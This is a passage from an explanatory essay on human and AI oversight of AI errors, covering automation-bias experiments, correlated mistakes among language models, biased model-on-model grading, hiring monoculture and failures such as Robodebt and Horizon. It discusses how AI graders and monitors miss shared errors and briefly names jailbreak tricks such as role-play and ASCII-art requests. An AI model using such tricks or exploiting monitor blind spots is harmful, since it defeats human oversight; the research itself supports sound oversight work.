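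People who have to work out an AI's error pattern by themselves may draw the wrong conclusion. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes. Knowing how a system works may not help either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people read different descriptions of a writing assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Those who read the one designed to explain how it worked understood it better but left more grammatical errors in their cover letters.

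### Noticing errors but following them anyway

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. "Bias" here means a habit, not an average error. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary biopsy because the software recommended it. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no alarm sounded.

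Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

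AI errors that follow a very simple pattern can still mislead people. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. An AI was wrong whenever 40% of the cells were dark and right otherwise, so 10 of its 60 recommendations were wrong. The students could check any recommendation by looking at the picture.

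Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong, but only 5% of the equally difficult samples in which 60% of the cells were dark. At first they did worse as the AI repeated its error, making significantly more mistakes on the second five of its errors than on the first five. After the AI was switched off, they still misclassified 19% of the kind of sample it had got wrong, compared with 3% of the equally difficult ones. Yet they knew the AI was fallible, estimating on average that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, slightly more than the true 17%.

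In a second experiment, with 198 people, 82% of those who received no warning said they had noticed errors by the AI. They still misclassified about 30% of the samples the AI got wrong. A short warning that AI systems can make mistakes reduced this to about 17%. But in a third experiment, with 243 people, participants made more mistakes with the AI than without it, even after reading the warning.

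Vicente and Matute's participants rejected most of the bad recommendations, and they may have had less reason to be careful than Bansal and colleagues' workers, who lost 16 cents for each mistake. Still, the experiments show that people can follow a wrong recommendation even when they know the system makes errors and have the evidence to recognise this one.

### Doctors given bad advice

Feedback may not help when the outcome of one case is weak evidence of whether the advice was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

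The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Even so, they gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The labels could appear accurate even though they were meaningless. At these treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 patients with the favourable label recover, and about 14 of the other 30, only because more patients in the first group got the drug. To discover this, the physician would have to compare recovery rates between the two labels among only the patients who got the drug. An auditor with a spreadsheet could do this easily, but it is hard for someone who sees patients one at a time and keeps no tally.

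This can't be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug. The physicians rated the useless drug at 68 for patients with the favourable label and 47 for the others. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels was partly reasonable, because the disease was invented and the physicians had no other information about the patients. The physicians also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI.

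Chatbots may be harder to overrule because they give reasons as well as answers. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that their fluent, assured language might increase automation bias, but reports finding no study testing this directly. Two recent randomised trials do, however, show that flawed explanations cause harm.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which did significantly worse than the group that got error-free suggestions. The chatbot used GPT-4o, an old model, but this matters little because the errors were not the model's own. It matters more whether they resembled the errors that current models make.

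Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none while answering exam questions. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while the correct ones didn't significantly improve it. Students who saw misleading explanations were also no better at telling from their own confidence which of their answers were right. The trial is weak evidence about competent reviewers, because students who saw no explanation answered only 21% of the 25 questions correctly (EndoAI, 2026), about the same as guessing among five options.

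Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. An employer could therefore ask staff to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, although this would lose some of the time the AI saves.

Doctors don't always copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help and doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers detected no differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about copied errors, but it also means the chatbot's good suggestions had no detectable effect on those decisions. The trial wasn't designed to test what doctors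 do when the advice is wrong.

### Can policies rely on human oversight?

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors in their ordinary work. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used government records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. Because of a technical fault, the software received some of these records as zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

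Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The correct score wasn't on their screens, so they must have recognised the extra risk from the phone call or the records. They seem to have been right, because after investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

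Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The software marked the riskiest cases for "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked this way, and 57% of those that the software had marked by mistake. In other words, they were more likely to overrule a wrong mark than a right one, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. (Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.)

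De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. It is unclear whether newer staff would do as well. The staff also seem to have corrected individual decisions without discovering the fault, perhaps because they saw only the score, not the data behind it. Overruling a bad score protects one family, but the software will keep producing bad scores until someone finds the cause.

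Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is much more pessimistic. Green examined 41 laws and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. In London, for example, police judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to jail people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Green argues that such policies can do harm by giving agencies false confidence in poor algorithms and shifting the blame for errors to front-line staff.

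Both conclusions can be right, because they answer different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff were more likely to reject a wrong score than a right one, and they were. Green asked whether a policy can depend on staff to stop errors, and staff who follow 57% of the mistaken marks aren't dependable enough for that. The hotline staff also had experience and an independent source of information, and the fault left visible discrepancies in individual cases. A general rule can't guarantee these advantages.

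Doctors did little to correct the hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, perhaps because any one patient's risk score might look reasonable on its own. Asking doctors to be more careful would probably not have revealed the problem.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that their staff can oversee it and then submit that evidence to public review. An agency could collect such evidence by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many its staff catch, as the researchers did in the trials with doctors. This would test only whether staff catch the errors the agency thought to plant, so the agency would still need to audit many decisions to look for others.

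### Mistakes without warning signs

Reviewers catch people's mistakes partly because they know when to expect them. Schneier and Sanders point out that many familiar safeguards depend on this knowledge. Casinos, for example, rotate dealers because people make more mistakes after doing the same task for too long. People also often reveal the limits of their knowledge, for instance by saying "I don't know".

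Language models, by contrast, sound just as confident when they are wrong. If their mistakes are also scattered across topics, as Schneier and Sanders argued, a reviewer with limited time doesn't know where to look. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers and a reviewer can check 200 answers. If 80% of the mistakes are in the hardest fifth of the questions, checking those 200 answers will find 40 mistakes. If the mistakes are spread evenly, checking any 200 answers will find about ten.

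Later evidence on how far AI mistakes differ from human ones is mixed. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that people and models often made different kinds of mistakes when they repeated strings of digits. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Models' mistakes clustered less than people's with one memory method (56%) and more with another (94%). The paper measured clustering within a single answer, whereas Schneier and Sanders wrote about clustering by topic.

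Other research has found more similarity between human and AI errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models were inconsistent in similar ways on everyday reasoning problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' errors fell into much the same mix of categories as people's. Neither result shows that a reviewer can tell which answers are wrong. A model with human-like errors might be more predictable, but a person prone to the same mistake is less likely to notice it.

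Schneier and Sanders themselves doubted that AI mistakes are always unlike human ones. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they can alter the results of an opinion poll. Some tricks that make models break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, though others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters.

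Another possible check is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different ways, which a person would find too annoying to put up with. This can restore some of the missing warning signs if inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong, as they were in the test of Qwen 2.5. A reviewer who sees only one answer doesn't get this warning, but software could repeat the question automatically and show how often the answer changed. This wouldn't reveal mistakes that the model repeats every time.

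## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

A different answer from another company's model can reveal a mistake that one model repeats on every run, but only if the two models go wrong on different cases. Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail on different cases, but the best-known test did not support this.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million.

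In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine, from points on a radar screen, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

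Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests that eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post about the experiment.

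The shared faults were subtle. One part of the task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring an angle, but the angle may be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results on a computer with limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so having the same teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes one-off mistakes and leaves the shared ones.

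In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, 27 of those programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. One mistake caused most of these shared failures. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. Agents using models from different companies made this mistake, and they made it in different programming languages.

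Ron and colleagues also had every possible trio of programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it. Voting worked much less well against mistakes that programs had in common. In nearly a third of the trios, at least two members failed on the same tests, so the wrong answer won.

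### When two language models are both wrong

Language models probably have more in common than 27 students do, since they learn from overlapping collections of text and their makers use similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards that record every model's answer to every question. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

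On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Two models that were both wrong picked the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

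Models from the same company agreed more than others, but on the first leaderboard accuracy made a bigger difference. Coming from the same company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy with more than 5. The oddest pair was an old Google model and one from a company called Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they picked the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

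*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The study covered 130 models and compared each one only with similarly accurate models from other developers. It used a different measure of similarity, which corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

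Most of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones by asking them which of two responses was better, when a reference answer was available. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The trend seems to have continued. One of the three strong models would dispute only about 40% of another's mistakes, by the earlier formula for second opinions.

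Pairing a strong model with a weak one lowers the correlation between their errors to 0.07, but the benefit is limited because someone has to settle many more disputes, most of them over correct answers. The six strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 89%, or 110 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Their correlations imply that a weak model would dispute about 62 of those mistakes and about 290 correct answers, while another strong model would dispute about 55 mistakes and 55 correct answers.

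### When one model grades another

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Errors that both models make distort the grades in a predictable way.

Suppose a grader gets 80 out of 100 four-option questions right and accepts any answer that matches its own. Model A gets 70 right, and 15 of its 30 mistakes are on questions the grader also gets wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the grader would accept five of those 15, plus 65 of A's correct answers. A would score 70, which happens to equal the number it got right. If their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, the grader would accept nine of the 15 and A would score 74.

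Model B is better than the grader and answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly. The grader also gets eight of B's ten missed questions wrong. It rejects 12 of B's correct answers because its own answers to them are wrong, and it accepts about five of B's mistakes, so B scores 83. The scores therefore show a difference of nine points between the models, when the real difference is 20.

When Kim and colleagues used leading models as graders, each one gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and too little to more accurate ones.

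A developer can't avoid the problem just by stopping models from grading their own work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was clearly better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The graders are now old, and a correlation doesn't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks, but the arithmetic above would produce the same result with any grader. Developers also use AI graders to choose training examples, so a mistake that the grader shares can pass into the next model as a correct answer.

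### How much are ten opinions worth?

A common response is to use a panel of graders instead of one. Its value depends on a formula that goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Suppose *N* models each make an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of all the errors is *N* variances plus a covariance of *rσ*² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives

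variance of the average error = *σ*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*

If *n* models had independent errors, the variance of their average would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With ten models and a correlation of 0.70, *n* is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As *N* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand models would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

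*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trading in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer is meant to reflect the crowd's confidence in it. The market got 67.6% of the questions right and a single copy got 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Varying the number of copies from five to 40 made no clear difference.

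When Begin and colleagues ran copies of four different models separately, copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68. This suggests that the copies in the market didn't agree only because each saw the price before it traded. A stronger objection is that the questions came from a test of common misconceptions and weren't forecasts, which probably makes shared errors more likely. Different models answering the same questions had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them provide about as much information as 2.2 independent models.

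Begin and colleagues blame much of the correlation on preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues tried a related training method on three small models and found that the correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. These results may both be right, since the rise was between copies of one model and the fall was between different models, but it remains unclear why models from different companies agree.

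In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, because their errors would be identical on every toss. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from unpredictable outcomes that would have affected any forecaster's errors in the same way.

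Mixing models still helps. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among several models on Metaculus tournament questions, and the best division used four different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings in people, where averaging estimates from different people helped more than averaging one person's repeated estimates.

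*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people more directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. Because their errors overlapped, the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, which should have happened less than once if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Across three sets of questions, the models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, and the human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8. This supports the idea that AI errors are more widely shared than human ones, but the test favors people. The right answer was defined as whatever most of them chose, so they could never all be wrong together.

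A higher effective number doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to their six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models might get the same questions wrong only because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that no one can call agreement excessive without first deciding how much agreement to expect. The study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on, uses a baseline that treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen.

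Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. On this reading, the models are barely more alike than we would expect from their abilities and the questions.

But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will classify the questions it affects as hard and detect no correlation beyond that. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which almost certainly share methods and data. The correlation nearly vanished, then reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show which explanation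 is right.

To test whether difficulty explains the shared errors, it can be measured without using the models in question. Kohli measured it by disagreement among people. On the main set of questions, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent models, and a finer measure still left at least two-thirds of the gap unexplained on every set. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of weak models, and the correlation between strong models hardly changed when difficulty was accounted for. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain all the shared errors, though it still could, since a question that is easy for people, or even for weak models, may be hard for every strong one.

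Someone who relies on a second model to catch errors can partly ignore this dispute. Knight and Leveson pointed out that when programs are in use, it matters only that they fail on the same input, not why. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the models fail together because they were trained similarly, a differently trained model may help. If the case is hard for any model, money would be better spent on a person or a new measurement than on another model.

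### How a better ranking can leave every firm worse off

Shared errors can also lower the quality of decisions when everyone uses the most accurate tool available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

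Suppose two firms are choosing among the same three candidates. The best is worth 10 to either firm, the second 5 and the third nothing. A ranking is either correct or puts the best candidate last. Each firm's interviewers are right 80% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A program that both firms can buy is right 93% of the time.

If both firms use the program, they miss the best candidate whenever it is wrong, which is 7% of the time. If both use their own interviewers, they miss the best candidate only when both sets are wrong, which is 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The less accurate method therefore does better overall. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

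| | Other firm uses its interviewers | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own interviewers | 7.30 | 7.11 |
| Firm uses the program | 7.76 | 7.15 |

Each firm does better with the program, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it and get 7.15, although they would have gotten 7.30 if both had kept their interviewers. This loss occurs only if the program's advantage over the interviewers falls within a certain range. If the program were more than 96% accurate, the firms would gain from sharing it.

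Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate shared ranking creates this trap, as long as two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

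These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking error, but not all. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm that hires second can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate ranking of its own.

The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the firms lose about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Robert Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos, shows that for any number of firms, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself, provided the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds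 that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better if they account for rivals pursuing the same candidates instead of simply following the ranking.

So the theorem is weak evidence of a large economic loss, but more interesting as an example of an error that is hard to notice. A firm that tests the program against its own interviewers will correctly find that the program is better. To detect the loss, someone would have to compare the whole market with one in which no firm had bought the program.

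### Rejected by every firm

Total value also doesn't show what happens to individuals. If each of ten employers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program with that error rate, the chance is 20%. Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one organisation is usually no great moral wrong, but becomes one when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities. In the same year, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure this effect, which they called outcome homogenization. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold write in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) that Bommasani and colleagues' results supported the idea that systems built from the same components tend to exclude the same people.

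Firms that use different models still reject many of the same applicants. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for real job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. This fell to about 20% when each firm used a different model, but it would have been 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants were presumably wrong for the job, but if any were qualified, no firm would discover the mistake because none would interview them.

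Peng and Garg concluded in a 2024 theoretical paper that, surprisingly, applicants can gain from monoculture on average. About as many people get hired either way, because the number of jobs stays the same. But when firms share a ranking, an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all and can choose the best of several offers. When firms rank applicants independently, the offers are spread across more people, and more of them have to take whatever they are offered.

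Kim and colleagues tested this in a second simulation, in which each of 30 firms hired one person. Applicants who found a job got closest to their first choice when all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to more firms. When rankings were random, someone who applied to all 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

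The firms themselves did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem suggests. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models had more errors in common than randomly chosen models would have, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

Creel and Hellman's complaint still applies when applicants benefit on average. The benefit goes to those the shared model rates highly, and a person it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply.

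### Drawing lots

Randomness can give a wrongly rejected applicant another chance. The simplest way to add it is to train each firm's model with a different random seed. Cohen and colleagues examined when this works. Suppose a program wrongly rejects a certain borderline applicant with 30% of the possible seeds. If ten firms copy one trained model, the applicant has a 30% chance of being rejected by all ten. If each firm trains its own version on the same data with its own seed, that chance falls to about six in a million.

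Training with a new random seed doesn't help if the error comes from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, such as a career in the merchant navy. A training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and every model trained on it may reject such applicants, whatever its seed. Tripling the training set cuts the chance to 5%. Cohen and colleagues proved that there is in general no substitute for more data when failures are of this kind.

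Firms could also randomise the decisions themselves. Jain, Creel and Wilson argued in 2024 that organisations should do so whenever they use machine learning to allocate something scarce. A firm might interview everyone with a very high score, reject everyone with a very low one and draw lots among the rest. If ten firms each gave a borderline applicant a 30% chance in separate draws, that applicant would have a 97% chance of at least one interview. If the firms all used the same vendor and it drew once for all of them, the chance would be only 30%.

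As with the bank's random loans in the earlier example, choosing applicants by lottery means that identical applications get different answers, but firms learn about people they would normally have rejected. Firms would also sometimes pass over a slightly better applicant. That seems reasonable near the cut-off, where the program's ranking is least informative. But a lottery there doesn't help a qualified applicant whom every firm's program scores far below the cut-off.

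## How much harm does a repeated error do before it is stopped?

When many employers share one program, a mistake in it keeps affecting applicants until somebody corrects it. The damage depends on how fast the program works as well as on how easily people can catch the mistake. A rough estimate is

number of errors = cases per day × error rate × days until correction

Suppose a clerk decides 20 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and the clerk's employer takes 500 days to discover and correct the problem. The clerk makes 200 errors in that time. A program with the same error rate decides 20,000 cases a day, and engineers correct it after ten days. It makes 4,000 errors, twenty times as many as the clerk, even though the engineers corrected the problem fifty times faster. To limit the program to 200 errors, they would have had to correct it within half a day.

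This comparison is a little unfair, because one clerk couldn't have done the program's work. An office that decides 20,000 cases a day needs a thousand such clerks, who would make 200,000 errors in 500 days. A program that replaces all of them does much less harm, provided that people correct it sooner and the number of cases stays the same.

Automation often increases the number of cases, because each decision takes so little work. Australia's welfare agency used to have staff review about 20,000 files a year for possible overpayments. In September 2016 it switched to an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, that sent out 20,000 notices a week. Even at the staff's error rate, the scheme would have made as many mistakes in a week as they made in a year.

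A large number of errors can also help people notice a problem. Suppose one in every 100 people who get a wrong decision complains, and the office investigates after five complaints. The investigation then begins after about 500 errors, which the program in the example makes in just over a day and the clerk in more than three years. But each further day of delay adds 400 errors if the program keeps running and less than one if the clerk keeps working, so the response to the first complaints matters most when the system is fast.

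### The worst case

Shared errors also make the total number of errors harder to predict. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the office should expect about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or roughly 10. It will almost never see more than 140. Now suppose all 10,000 decisions depend on a single rule, which has a 1% chance of being wrong for everybody. The expected number of errors is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 10,000.

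Most systems fall between these extremes. If *n* decisions each have a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the total is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*])

The term in square brackets is the one that limited the value of a panel of similar models. Because of it, a correlation of only 0.01 across 10,000 decisions raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

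An organisation takes a risk when it starts using a program, because it doesn't know whether the program has a fault that affects everyone. A program that always misjudges the same 1% of cases doesn't carry this risk, because it makes about 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions.

Two systems that make the same number of errors on average can also do different amounts of harm. If an appeals office can correct 20 decisions a day, it clears 100 errors in five days, but 10,000 errors take 500 days, and the average victim waits about 250. But 10,000 simultaneous errors are hard to overlook, and the office may be able to reverse them all with one ruling.

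### Five failures

Robodebt's main fault was a simple averaging error. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the scheme estimated this by averaging employers' reports to the tax office, which often covered a whole year. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$13,000, which averages to A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which the person correctly declared no income. Unless the person could prove otherwise, the agency demanded money back, and it often added a 10% penalty.

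In November 2014, before the scheme began, the government's own lawyers advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it.

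Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. With MiDAS, the agency could accuse people of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The system sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, and it treated people who didn't answer a questionnaire as guilty, although many never saw it. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automated accusations and found that 93% were wrong.

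Horizon, the accounting system that British post offices began using in 1999, sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't. The Post Office made branch managers pay the supposed shortfalls. It prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison.

The failure at CrowdStrike, an American security company, was much shorter. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that required its software to read a 21st value from a list of only 20. Windows computers that loaded the update crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Earlier updates had never needed the 21st value, so the company's tests missed the mismatch.

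The fifth case involves Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The updated software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

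| | First warning | Official admission | Correction | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | New debts based only on averaging stopped in November 2019; refunds began in 2020 | About 433,000 people |
| MiDAS | By April 2015, when claimants sued | December 2016, after the agency's review | Fully automated fraud findings stopped in August 2015; refunds followed in 2017 | About 40,000 people |
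| Horizon | 2000, from branch managers | December 2019, after a court defeat | Parliament overturned the remaining convictions in 2024 | More than 900 people prosecuted; thousands more lost money |
| CrowdStrike | 19 July 2024, within minutes | The same day | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes; most computers repaired within ten days | About 8.5 million computers |
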